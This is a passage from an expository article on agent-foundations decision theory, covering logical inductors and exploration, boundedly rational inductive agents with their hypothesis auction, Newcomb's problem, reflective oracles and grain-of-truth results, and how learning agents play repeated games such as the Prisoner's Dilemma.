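Another reader asked whether a single trader with most of the wealth represents the real difficulty. Eisenstat answered that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to consider something like the worst case. The reader also suggested adding traders who bet that each action has at least a small chance of being taken. Eisenstat replied that the wealthy trader would still lose nothing, because its bets are settled only if the agent takes the $10, whatever probability the market gives that action.

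Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* proposes giving each trader a possible action as input and having it predict what would follow. The inductor then scores traders on their predictions for the actions the agent actually took. Benson-Tilsen concedes that the scheme probably has the same problem, since a trader could make accurate predictions for every action the agent takes and absurd ones for all the others without losing anything.

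### Trying the other action

The usual remedy is exploration, which means occasionally taking each action, whatever its expected value, to learn what it does. In Garrabrant's version, the agent first looks at the prices of "I take the $5" and "I take the $10". If either price is below some small number ε, the agent takes the corresponding action. Otherwise, it compares expected utilities. The inductor can't firmly predict that the agent will never take the $10, because that prediction would make the agent take it. The agent ends up exploring at irregular times that its inductor can't predict.

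Now, whenever the agent takes the $10, the wealthy trader pays $1 on each contract it sold for a cent, and eventually it can no longer hold the price down. Garrabrant's exploring agent learns to take the $10 all but about a fraction ε of the time. This works only if the trader can't predict when the agent will explore. If it could, it could stop selling on those days and keep its money.

An agent that explores with ε = 0.01 takes about ten actions it thinks are inferior in every 1,000 decisions, and one of them might be a disaster. Garrabrant thinks a more serious problem with exploration is that an action may have different consequences when the agent takes it unpredictably.

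He gives the example of an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma whose opponent is about as powerful and tries to imitate it. Suppose the opponent plays whichever move it thinks the agent is more likely to make. While the agent usually cooperates, the opponent cooperates too, and each gets 3. When the agent defects to explore, the opponent cannot foresee it and still cooperates, so the agent gets 5. The agent therefore learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect defection, and both get 1. Exploring doesn't lead the agent back to cooperation, because the opponent doesn't foresee exploratory cooperation either, so the agent gets 0 from it. The agent always finds that the opponent's move doesn't depend on the move the agent makes, although the agent's usual behaviour determines what the opponent does.

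Demski and Garrabrant describe an applicant for a job as a security guard, in a world where everyone explores. The interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A theft committed as an exploration may well go unpunished, because the interviewer could not have predicted it or sees no point in punishing a one-off. An applicant who concluded from this that stealing is worthwhile, and planned to do it regularly, would not get the job.

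Garrabrant also calculates what happens when a prediction directly affects the reward. Suppose the agent receives the note it takes plus $100 multiplied by its own inductor's probability that it will take the $5. Garrabrant uses proportionally smaller amounts, which doesn't change the result. With ε = 0.01, an agent that takes the $5 whenever it isn't exploring gets about $104 a day, while one that usually takes the $10 gets about $11. But the agent learns to take the $10, because the inductor's probability doesn't depend on whether the agent explores that day, so on any given day taking the $10 earns $5 more.

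A predictor powerful enough to foresee the exploration would remove this difficulty, because it would reward an exploratory $5 and penalise an exploratory $10. Garrabrant's second obstacle, about facts the agent has already learned, would remain. An opponent of similar power to the agent can't foresee the exploration, so the agent learns what happens when it takes an action the opponent did not predict, rather than what would happen if the opponent had predicted it.

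### An offer that depends on the agent's program

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to do without beliefs about untaken actions. They motivated this with a decision problem called the Simplified Adversarial Offer. The agent chooses between a safe option, which pays ½, and a contrary option, which pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option on this same problem and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a deterministic, logically omniscient agent always takes the more valuable option. It knows what its own program will choose. If the program chooses the safe option, which is worth ½, then the contrary option is worth 1 and the agent should have taken that instead. If the program chooses the contrary option, that option is worth 0 and the agent should have taken the safe one. Either choice contradicts the assumption, so no such agent exists. The matching game leads to a similar contradiction but requires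 two omniscient programs.

The safe option is still clearly the sensible choice. No agent ever gets the 1, because the contrary option is worthless when taken, so a deterministic agent can get only ½ or nothing. The contradiction comes from asking what the contrary option would have been worth if the agent had taken it while its program chose the safe one.

### Promises and tests

In the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues, an agent faces a sequence of decision problems. In each round it picks one of a finite set of options and estimates the reward it will get, then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory does not define what reward the other options would have given.

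The agent draws on a class of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. In every round, each hypothesis recommends an action and makes a promise, which is the reward it predicts if the agent takes that action. A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, satisfies two conditions.

- **No overestimation.** Write eₜ for the agent's estimate in round t and rₜ for its reward. In the limit, the average of eₜ − rₜ must not be above 0.
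- **Coverage.** The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where the hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate. If it does so infinitely often, it must have a test set to justify this. A test set is a set of rounds in which the agent did what the hypothesis recommended. The hypothesis's record is the sum of rewards minus promises over the tests so far, and in the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis, this record must fall without limit.

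Each condition constrains the agent little by itself. An agent that only had to avoid overestimating could always estimate 0, whatever it chose. If it only had to satisfy coverage, it could estimate 1 in every round, since no hypothesis can promise more. Together, the conditions require the agent's estimates to be at least as high as what any hypothesis that keeps its promises offers, and require the agent to earn what it estimates.

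In the adversarial offer, one hypothesis always recommends the safe option and promises ½. That option pays exactly ½, so the hypothesis's record is 0 on any test set. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, and from some round on the agent's estimates are at least ½. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, its rewards must average at least ½ in the limit. The contrary option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the proportion of rounds in which the agent takes the safe option must approach 1.

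Another hypothesis may recommend the opposite option and promise a reward of 1. If the agent keeps rejecting this hypothesis, it must keep testing it, but each test lowers the hypothesis's record by 1. The agent never has to decide what reward the opposite option would have given in the rounds without a test.

Suppose that in round t, the agent can take either a sure payment xₜ or the value of the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π. A hypothesis that recommends the sure payment and promises xₜ is always right, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least xₜ. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent's tests are unrelated to the values of the digits, the reward averages ½, and this hypothesis's record gains about 0.01 per test. After 10,000 tests, the expected gain is 100, while chance typically moves the total by about 50. After a million tests, the figures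 are 10,000 and 500. Because the expected gain outgrows the effect of chance, the record doesn't fall without limit, so the agent's estimates must also eventually be at least 0.49.

The same argument works for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. In the limit, the agent has to estimate at least ½ or xₜ, whichever is higher, and its rewards have to match those estimates on average. If it can't predict the digits, it can manage this only if, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds, it bets on the digit when xₜ is below ½ and takes the sure payment when xₜ is above ½. If the sure payment is always 0.6, for example, the agent learns to take it.

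Oesterheld and colleagues define "can't predict" using a standard notion of randomness. A bet's outcomes are unpredictable if no selection rule that runs within the relevant time limit can pick out in advance an infinite set of rounds whose average payoff differs from the expected one. They prove that a BRIA earns at least the expected value of such a bet. It also earns at least the expected value of a truly random lottery, and at least the guaranteed minimum of any option whose minimum is quick to calculate. So a BRIA learns to do at least as well as it would by walking away, and therefore avoids Dutch books in the limit.

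The promises prevent a mistake the agent could make if it tried out policies and followed whichever had earned the most. Suppose the agent picks a number from a list and receives that number. One policy always picks the highest number. A worse policy picks the lowest number above ½ if there is one, and otherwise the highest. If the agent tests the better policy on the list 0.2, 0.4 and the worse one on the list 0.6, 0.9, they earn 0.4 and 0.6, so the worse policy looks better. But the better policy can promise 0.4 on the first list and 0.9 on the second. It keeps both promises, so the agent has no grounds for rejecting it.

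### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at 0 and receives a small allowance each round. The hypothesis bids its promise, or its whole balance if that is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and adopts the bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the agent's reward.

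The allowances must continue indefinitely, because a good hypothesis might start with a run of bad luck and need another chance. But they must also become small, or hypotheses that overestimate their rewards would keep winning. One suitable rule gives the i-th hypothesis 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's total then grows without limit, while the average amount paid out per round approaches 0.

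Suppose only two hypotheses compete in the adversarial offer. The first on the list recommends the contrary option and promises 1, and the second recommends the safe option and promises ½. Whenever the first wins, it pays its bid and gets nothing back. It must then save more than ½ from its allowance to win again, which takes longer each time. Its allowance over the first million rounds totals about 14.4, enough for fewer than 30 wins. In nearly all the other rounds, the agent takes the safe option.

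The auction satisfies both conditions. When the agent overestimates, the winning hypothesis loses exactly that amount. No balance can go below 0, so total overestimation can't exceed total allowances. Under the rule above, allowances for all the hypotheses come to about 23.7 over a million rounds, so the agent's average overestimate is at most 0.000024. As for coverage, a hypothesis that promises more than the winning bid must have a balance too small to bid what it promised. If this happens infinitely often, the hypothesis has lost an unlimited amount of allowance by failing to keep its promises in rounds it won, and those rounds are its test set.

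This also stops the wealthy trader in the five-and-ten problem, which kept the agent from taking the $10 by betting on what would happen if it did. In the auction, a hypothesis makes a promise only about the action it recommends. A rich hypothesis could keep the agent taking the $5 by bidding 1 each time, but it would lose 0.5 a round and use up a fortune of 1,000 in about 2,000 rounds.

The auction needs little computation. If the time needed to run each hypothesis grows no faster than some function g(t), the whole agent can run in time g(t) × q(t), where q grows as slowly as one likes. The agent starts with a few hypotheses and gradually adds more, and it does little besides run them and find the highest bid. Logical induction is far slower because it has to search for prices every day.

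Except in trivial cases, no BRIA can be quite as fast as its hypotheses. If one were, some hypothesis could compute the agent's next action, recommend a different one and promise a reward of 1. The agent would repeatedly reject this hypothesis without ever testing it, which violates coverage.

A BRIA still has to explore, and this can be harmful. It can test a hypothesis only by doing what the hypothesis recommends, so it will occasionally follow a disastrous one. In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld contrasted this with a logical inductor, which can test an untried trader by giving it a tiny sum to bet, with hardly any effect on prices. Someone who ignores a forecast can still check it later, but someone who ignores advice to exercise more never learns whether the advice was good.

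### The long run, one round at a time

The BRIA criterion constrains an agent only in the limit, so an agent could choose absurdly for the first million rounds and still satisfy it. Nor does the criterion determine how to make a single bet on a remote digit of π. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could tell people in practice at what odds to bet on a mathematical conjecture, so they settle for an agent that learns. How fast it learns depends on how soon the right hypothesis gets money and how much money bad hypotheses get. Larger allowances help the agent find good hypotheses sooner, but they also lead it to follow more bad advice afterwards.

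A BRIA's choices need not converge, unlike a logical inductor's prices. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of an agent that prices bets on coin tosses. It learns to say ½ almost all the time, but it still gives every other available answer infinitely often, though less and less frequently, because some hypothesis recommends it.

The theory also treats each round separately. If a blue box gives a high reward today but makes the rewards in the next 1,000 rounds low, a BRIA learns to take it. Oesterheld suggested having hypotheses bid on the total of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. But if a hypothesis had a good plan for 100 steps, another hypothesis could win the auction at step 50 and ruin the plan, so the first would bid less than the plan is worth. He had not analysed this version in detail.

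### Regret and Newcomb's problem

In many theories of learning, an agent instead tries to minimise regret, the amount by which the best fixed strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have outperformed it. Calculating regret requires a value for every option in every round, including those the agent didn't take. In the adversarial offer, no deterministic agent can get its average regret below ¼. An agent that always takes the ½ is counted as missing a payment of 1 every time, although it could never have collected that payment.

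Randomising solves this if the environment cannot predict the agent's random choices. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can nearly always randomise in this way, but they object to a theory of rationality that depends on it. They also show that minimising regret can mean minimising reward. In their example, the agent chooses option A with probability p, and the environment reads p and sets the values of both options:

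| Probability of A (p) | Value of A | Value of B | Average reward | Average regret for not always choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.563 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

An agent gets the most by always choosing A, but in hindsight B is always worth more. An agent must therefore always choose B to have no regret, and it then gets 0.25. The BRIA criterion neither requires nor forbids randomising, and it compares the agent only with hypotheses the agent has tested.

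The table describes a version of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes the original with two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. Before the agent chooses, a very accurate predictor puts the $1 million in the opaque box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

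Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because their contents are already fixed and the second box adds $1,000 whatever the other contains. The argument for defecting against an opponent whose probability of cooperating is fixed has the same form. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected payoff given that the agent takes it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents who take one box average $990,000 and agents who take both average $11,000, so evidential decision theory recommends taking one.

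BRIAs learn to take one box. A hypothesis that recommends this and promises slightly less than the average reward earns what it promises, while one that recommends both boxes and promises more does not. A causal decision theorist could object that the agent forgoes $1,000 every time. This objection can't be stated within the theory, which assigns no value to taking the box the agent left behind. Whether that is a strength depends on whether such values mean anything when the environment contains a prediction of the agent, and the adversarial offer is a good reason to doubt that they always do.

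The result also needs a predictor that foresees the agent's tests. Suppose a BRIA usually takes both boxes and the predictor knows only its usual behaviour. When the agent tests taking one box, that box is empty, so the hypothesis that promised nearly a million fails and the agent has good reason to reject it. The exploring agent fell into the same trap with its imitator. The auction is deterministic, so a predictor that can run the agent's program will foresee every test. An opponent with similar computing power may not be able to foresee them, and it may be another BRIA that is also still learning.

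## What do two such agents learn about each other over repeated play?

An agent that meets the same opponent many times can learn from that opponent's moves. But the opponent is learning too, so its behaviour may change as the agent starts to predict it. Game theorists study this problem in repeated games, where the same players play one game round after round. A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each move after every possible history of play. Players may care less about later rounds, and a discount factor measures how much less. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

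A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only her own. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single Prisoner's Dilemma, but the repeated game has others. In one of them, both players use the grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, they each get 3 a round, for a discounted total of 30. A player who defects against a grim trigger gets 5 once and then at most 1 a round, for a discounted total of at most 14.

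### Learning an opponent's strategy

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed how players might reach an equilibrium by learning. In their model, each player knows her own payoffs and sees every move. She starts with a prior over her opponent's possible strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule, and always makes the best reply to her current beliefs. If each prior gives positive probability to the opponent's actual strategy, a condition called the grain of truth, the players eventually behave almost exactly as they would in an ε-Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, nobody could gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategy.

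A player can learn to predict her opponent even if she gives the opponent's true strategy only a tiny prior probability. Suppose that strategy is deterministic and its prior is 1/1,000. The probability she gives to the whole sequence of moves she sees can never fall below 1/1,000, because the true strategy alone contributes that much. This probability is the product of the probabilities she gives to the opponent's actual move in each round. At most nine of these can be ½ or less, because ten would bring the product down to 1/1,024 or lower. If the true strategy's prior were 0, no evidence could raise its probability.

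*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the grain of truth condition with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player considers only the grim trigger and strategies that act like it up to some round and defect from then on. Suppose a player with a discount factor of 0.9 is sure that her opponent will cooperate this round. She thinks the opponent will start defecting next round with probability q, and will otherwise play the grim trigger throughout. Her expected total is 30 − 18.9q if she cooperates until the opponent defects and 14 if she defects now, so she should defect now if q is above about 0.85. Either way, her best reply is one of the strategies her opponent considered possible. Both players have a grain of truth, and they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

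### Why priors leave out the real opponent

Adding tit for tat to the list breaks this arrangement. A player who might be facing tit for tat has a reason to cooperate once after a breakdown, to see whether her opponent will start cooperating again, and to give up if the opponent doesn't. No strategy on the list does this, so her opponent's prior assigns probability 0 to her real strategy.

One could add an agent's strategy to her opponent's prior, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why such additions may never end. Changing the opponent's prior changes its best reply, and the agent's own prior may not contain the new reply. If she adds it, her best reply changes in turn. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that already contains the best replies to beliefs about that class.

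The class of all programs doesn't work. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher gets 1 if the coins match, the mismatcher gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. Suppose the matcher is a deterministic program whose prior gives every program positive probability. The mismatcher could be a program that runs the matcher's code and shows the opposite side. The matcher's prior includes this program, so the matcher should learn to predict it and start winning, yet it loses every round. So no program can be a Bayesian with such a prior. Leike and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, and two players cannot each be more powerful than the other.

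### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano had introduced a way around this in 2015. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions of the form "does program T print 1 with probability greater than p?" T can toss coins, and it can also consult the same oracle. For programs that always print either 0 or 1, the rules are:

- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
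- If it is less than p, the oracle answers no.
- If it is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose at random.

The oracle has similar freedom when a program might run for ever without printing anything.

Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will print 1 with probability greater than ½, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program prints 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is below ½, the program prints 1 more than half the time, so the oracle should always answer yes, which contradicts q being below ½. A q above ½ leads to a similar contradiction. The oracle must therefore answer yes with probability exactly ½. The program then also prints 1 with probability ½, and in that case the rules allow the oracle to answer randomly.

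The same reasoning applies to matching pennies. The matcher asks the oracle whether the mismatcher will show heads with probability greater than ½, and shows heads if so. The mismatcher asks the same question about the matcher, and shows tails if so. If the mismatcher were more likely to show heads, the matcher would always show heads, so the mismatcher would always show tails, which is a contradiction. Assuming it is more likely to show tails leads to the same contradiction. Each must therefore show heads half the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Two logically omniscient programs could not both play this game well, because each would know the other's move. The oracle avoids this problem by leaving each player uncertain of the other's move.

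The players also avoid the endless loop in which two programs simulate each other, because they consult the oracle instead of running each other's code. But this doesn't make them cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting gives each player a higher payoff whatever the oracle outputs about the opponent.

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues proved that at least one such oracle is limit-computable. Their program goes through all questions in a fixed order. At stage k, it chooses approximate answers to the first k questions and runs each program those questions mention for k steps, looking for a contradiction. If every way of extending its earlier answers leads to a contradiction, it goes back and changes them. Each stage has finitely many options, so the program's choices eventually stabilise, though nobody can tell when.

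### A prior that contains its own best replies

Leike and colleagues solve this using the class of all strategies that a program can carry out with a reflective oracle. The class contains every computable strategy, since a program can ignore the oracle. It also contains a suitable weighted average of all its members and a best reply to any such average. A program can approximate the value of each move as closely as it likes, but it can never be certain that two values are exactly equal. It therefore asks the oracle which move is better, and if they are equal, either answer will do. A Bayesian player whose prior covers the whole class thus plays a strategy in the class, so an opponent with a similar prior has a grain of truth.

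In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues used this class to satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with such priors come to play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium. If they care little about the future, players of matching pennies end up showing each side about half the time, although Bayesian rationality doesn't require anyone to randomise. The 2016 paper suggested a similar result, but Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote that paper, write that neither its statement nor its proof of the result was fully correct. The 2016 paper also claimed that each player must know that the others are Bayesian, which is unnecessary.

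Earlier theorems had suggested that no such class existed. Dean Foster and Peyton Young considered matching pennies with a small random amount added to each payoff. A rational player randomises only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her, and with the random amounts added, an exact tie has probability zero. Players who don't randomise must either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit their predictions. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class doesn't allow payoffs to vary by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to create exact ties. John Nachbar had proved that several reasonable conditions on a class of strategies conflict. His result doesn't rule out the oracle class because one of those conditions requires randomising strategies to have deterministic counterparts in the class, and some of the oracle class's strategies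 have none.

The assumption that all the players share one oracle is harder to defend. Suppose two players win only if their coins match, and each asks the oracle what the other will do. A shared oracle may predict heads for both or tails for both, and either prediction would come true, so the oracle in effect determines which equilibrium they play. If the players used different oracles, one player might show heads and the other tails. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what would justify a shared oracle in general, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

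### Players who do not know the game

A grain of truth does not guarantee good play if the players also have to learn the game. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two Bayesian agents play matching pennies badly for ever. The matcher repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, while the mismatcher always shows heads. The matcher wins two rounds in three, though it could win every round by always showing heads. The mismatcher wins only the third, but could win them all by repeating tails, tails, heads.

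Both agents keep to their routines because each has what Leike and colleagues call a dogmatic prior. Each believes that if it ever departs from its routine, it will almost certainly get 0 forever. If the mismatcher gives this a probability of 99%, it expects at most 0.01 a round from departing, compared with about 0.33 from its routine. It therefore never departs, and since it accurately predicts what happens when it follows its routine, it sees no evidence against its belief about departing. The wealthy trader in the five-and-ten problem survived in much the same way, by making bets that were never settled.

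Players who know the payoffs can't have this fear, but they can still be wrong about how an opponent would react. Suppose a player always cooperates because she thinks her opponent would punish a single defection forever, when it would actually forgive her. Her strategy is not the best reply to the real opponent, but both players cooperate in every round, just as two grim-trigger players would. Kalai and Lehrer proved that in a known repeated game, players who are wrong only about moves that nobody makes still behave as they would in some Nash equilibrium.

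Leike and colleagues use Thompson sampling for unknown games. The agent draws a hypothesis at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, and acts as if that hypothesis were true for a stretch of rounds. It then updates its beliefs and draws again. An agent with a dogmatic prior will occasionally draw a hypothesis under which departing from its routine is safe, so it will depart and learn whether it is safe.

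Leike and colleagues proved that if all the players use Thompson sampling over the oracle class, then for any ε > 0, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best reply approaches 1 over time. This holds in every computable game, even a single long game that never repeats. The players don't have to know the rules, or even that they have opponents. They may never learn how opponents would act in situations that don't arise, so the result is weaker than an equilibrium in which every player would respond well to any move.

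These strategies are limit-computable because some reflective oracle is. Like a limit-computable prior, they show what is possible in principle but are not a usable method.

"Best reply" here also means best from the current position, even if the player's own exploration has ruined that position. Suppose a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma believes that her opponent is a grim trigger with probability 0.9 and CooperateBot with probability 0.1. These opponents behave identically until she defects. With a discount factor of 0.9, defecting gives her a total of 14 against the grim trigger and 50 against CooperateBot, for an average of 17.6. Cooperating forever gives her 30, so a Bayesian player does that. A player who uses Thompson sampling has a one in ten chance of drawing CooperateBot each time she samples, and defects when she does. After 22 draws, the chance that she has defected is about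 90%. Once she defects against a grim trigger, she gets 1 in each later round, but by the theorem's standard she is still playing optimally because defecting is now her best reply.

### Agents that predict themselves

In the models so far, each player has beliefs about her environment, including her opponent, and chooses her own move separately. Meulemans and colleagues study embedded Bayesian agents, whose hypotheses each describe a whole universe, including the agent's own actions. The agent updates on its own actions as well as on what it observes, so choosing to cooperate can be evidence that a similar opponent is cooperating too.

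The main example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a discount factor of 0, so neither player cares about retaliation. Each player starts with some credence that her opponent is an exact copy of her, and otherwise thinks its strategy is unrelated to hers. The players really are copies, so they make the same move every round. Each matching move raises their credence that they are copies, since an unrelated opponent might have moved differently.

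Suppose the credence starts at 10% and both players have defected in every round so far:

| Chance that an unrelated opponent would have defected every time | Credence that the opponent is a copy | Better move |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (before the first round) | 10% | Defect |
| 50% | 18% | Defect |
| 5% | 69% | Cooperate |

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent does better to cooperate if its credence that its opponent is a copy is above ½, and to defect if it is below ⅓, whatever an unrelated opponent would do. Between ⅓ and ½, the better choice depends on how likely an unrelated opponent is to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues use payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, for which the only threshold is ½. They show that their players defect until their credence passes ½ and then cooperate for ever. If the starting credence is too low, it never passes ½. A starting credence of 10%, for example, is too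 low if an unrelated opponent has at least a one in nine chance of defecting for ever.

The outcome therefore depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue for starting with a high credence that the opponent is a copy, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. That gives someone who already favours simple hypotheses a reason to adopt that prior, but it doesn't show that any particular opponent is a copy.

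Self-prediction alone does not produce this cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if an agent's beliefs about itself and its environment are independent, its best replies are the same as an ordinary Bayesian agent's. Wyeth and colleagues' agents also predict their own future moves, using a reflective oracle, but keep the two sets of beliefs separate.

If their beliefs contain a grain of truth, embedded agents in a repeated game converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each player does what is best according to her beliefs, and those beliefs closely match what happens. Her beliefs must also give every possible move some probability, because otherwise she could not work out what she would learn from a move she never makes. Two players may both cooperate because each thinks that her defection would mean the other was defecting too. This is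 correct if the players are copies. Otherwise it may be false, but neither will find out while both keep cooperating.

### Logical inductors and correlated equilibria

Logical inductors also learn about an opponent from experience, without an oracle. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* considers agents that use an inductor's conditional prices to choose the best move for the current round and explore less and less often.

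A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of players' moves. If a mediator drew a combination from this known distribution and privately told each player her own move, no player could expect to gain by disobeying, given what she could infer about the others' moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection, because a player told to cooperate always gains by disobeying. Learning agents have no mediator, but how often each combination of moves occurs over many rounds can form such a distribution.

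The argument that inductors reach one adapts a 1997 proof about players who learn from their opponents' past moves:

1. Take all the rounds in which an agent chose a particular move, leaving out the rare explorations. In each of them, its prices made that move look best.
2. Group these rounds by price. If the opponent's moves in some group kept occurring more or less often than the prices predicted, a trader could exploit the difference, so in the long run the frequencies and the prices must roughly agree.
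3. If a move is the best reply to the frequencies in every group, it is also the best reply to the overall frequencies. For example, if a matcher shows heads whenever it expects heads with probability 0.6 or 0.8, the opponent's overall frequency of heads in those rounds is somewhere between the two, so heads is still best.

The last step requires assuming that, in the limit, an agent's own move is not evidence about its opponent's. An inductor's conditional prices show how good a move is given that the agent makes it. In a correlated equilibrium, the recommended move must be the best reply to a distribution of opponents' moves that stays the same if the player deviates. These two standards can differ when the agent's move is evidence about its opponent's.

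Two inductors may not reach a correlated equilibrium when one is much stronger than the other. Suppose the weaker one is the mismatcher in matching pennies, but also gets 0.1 when both show heads. The stronger one can work out which move the weaker one considers best, but can't predict when it will explore. Both end up showing heads almost every time. This isn't a correlated equilibrium, because the weaker one would get 1 by showing tails against an opponent who always shows heads.

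The weaker inductor stays with heads because tails doesn't look better to it. When it explores by showing tails, it surprises its opponent and gets 1. If these successes made tails look worth more than 0.1, it would start choosing tails deliberately, and its opponent would foresee this and match it. It shows tails less and less often, and in the end about a tenth of those tails are surprises. It therefore expects its opponent to show tails about 90% of the time if it shows tails itself, and almost never if it shows heads.

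Inductors of equal strength may violate the assumption too. A reader of the article asked whether anyone could prove the assumption in a non-trivial case, such as perfectly symmetric players. If two copies of one deterministic agent explore on the same days, their moves always match, so each move is perfect evidence about the other. The convergence result then doesn't apply, so it doesn't imply that they will defect.

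The article also gives an example of how inductors might reach a correlated equilibrium that is not a Nash equilibrium. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose a driver gets 4 for going straight while the other swerves, 3 if both swerve, 1 for swerving alone and 0 for a crash. Inductor A has a wealthy trader that makes swerving look bad on even-numbered days, and inductor B has one that does so on odd-numbered days. Each inductor learns to swerve on days when the other goes straight. The pattern probably continues after the traders run out of money, because an inductor that explores by going straight on a day when it usually swerves will crash.

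By taking turns, the drivers average 2.5 each and almost never crash. Chicken has two Nash equilibria in which one driver always swerves and the other always goes straight, and a third in which both choose at random. In the third, with these payoffs, each driver goes straight half the time, so they crash in a quarter of rounds and average only 2 each. Taking turns is a correlated equilibrium of the single game and a Nash equilibrium of the repeated one, though it matches none of these three. The article argues that it is plausible that inductors generally settle into such patterns, but does not prove it.

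### What two BRIAs can settle on

A BRIA keeps testing hypotheses and follows those that yield the rewards they promise. It has no beliefs about what its opponent would do if the BRIA moved differently. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for two BRIAs playing the same game repeatedly, meaning that a wide range of outcomes is possible.

The theorem depends on each player's maximin payoff, the most she can guarantee by choosing a move without randomizing, whatever her opponent does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating guarantees 0 and defecting guarantees 1, so the maximin payoff is 1. An agent that follows a hypothesis recommending defection and promising 1 always receives at least 1, so a BRIA that considers this hypothesis must average at least 1 in the limit. Conversely, for any distribution of joint moves that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, there are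 two BRIAs whose long-run frequencies of joint moves are arbitrarily close to it. They might almost always cooperate and average nearly 3 each, take turns exploiting each other and average about 2.5, or defect in nearly every round and average only slightly more than 1.

The proof constructs such a pair. For mutual cooperation, let both agents estimate their reward at 2 in every round, and let them use a shared random sequence to choose among five kinds of round:

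| Share of rounds | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Which agent is testing hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | Cooperates | Cooperates | Neither |
| 1% | Cooperates | Defects | Agent 1 |
| 1% | Defects | Defects | Agent 1 |
| 1% | Defects | Cooperates | Agent 2 |
| 1% | Defects | Defects | Agent 2 |

Each agent averages 2.95, so neither overestimates its rewards. One hypothesis recommends defecting and promises 5, but the agent tests it only when the opponent is also defecting. Each test yields 1, so the hypothesis's record falls by 4 and the agent is justified in rejecting it. Even a hypothesis that recommends cooperating and promises 2.9 fails its tests, because the agent tests it only when the opponent defects. The BRIA criterion allows this because it doesn't require tests to happen in typical rounds.

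The theorem thus shows that lasting cooperation is compatible with the criterion, but not that two independently designed BRIAs would learn to cooperate. The construction takes careful coordination, because each agent must always defect while the other is running a test. Oesterheld and colleagues emphasise that some other learning methods, including those that minimise regret, necessarily end in defection. They also distinguish their result from the usual folk theorems for repeated games, because BRIAs aim only for the current round's reward, while players in those theorems cooperate out of fear of future punishment.

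The guarantee is weaker in matching pennies because any definite move might lose, which makes the maximin payoff 0. Two BRIAs can therefore settle into a pattern where one wins 99% of the time. Bayesian players who know the game, have a grain of truth and care little about the future would each win about half the time.

### Influence now and influence later

A move in a repeated game can matter in two ways beyond its immediate payoff. It can be evidence about what the opponent is doing in the same round, and it can change what the opponent does later. The agents reach different outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma largely because they treat these influences differently:

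| Agent | Own move as evidence about the same round | Effects on later rounds | Possible lasting outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayesian | None | Counted | Cooperation or defection |
| Embedded Bayesian | Depends on its prior | Counted | Cooperation or defection |
| Logical inductors of similar strength | None, by assumption | Ignored | Defection |
| BRIA | No belief needed | Ignored | Any mixture that averages more than 1 for each player |

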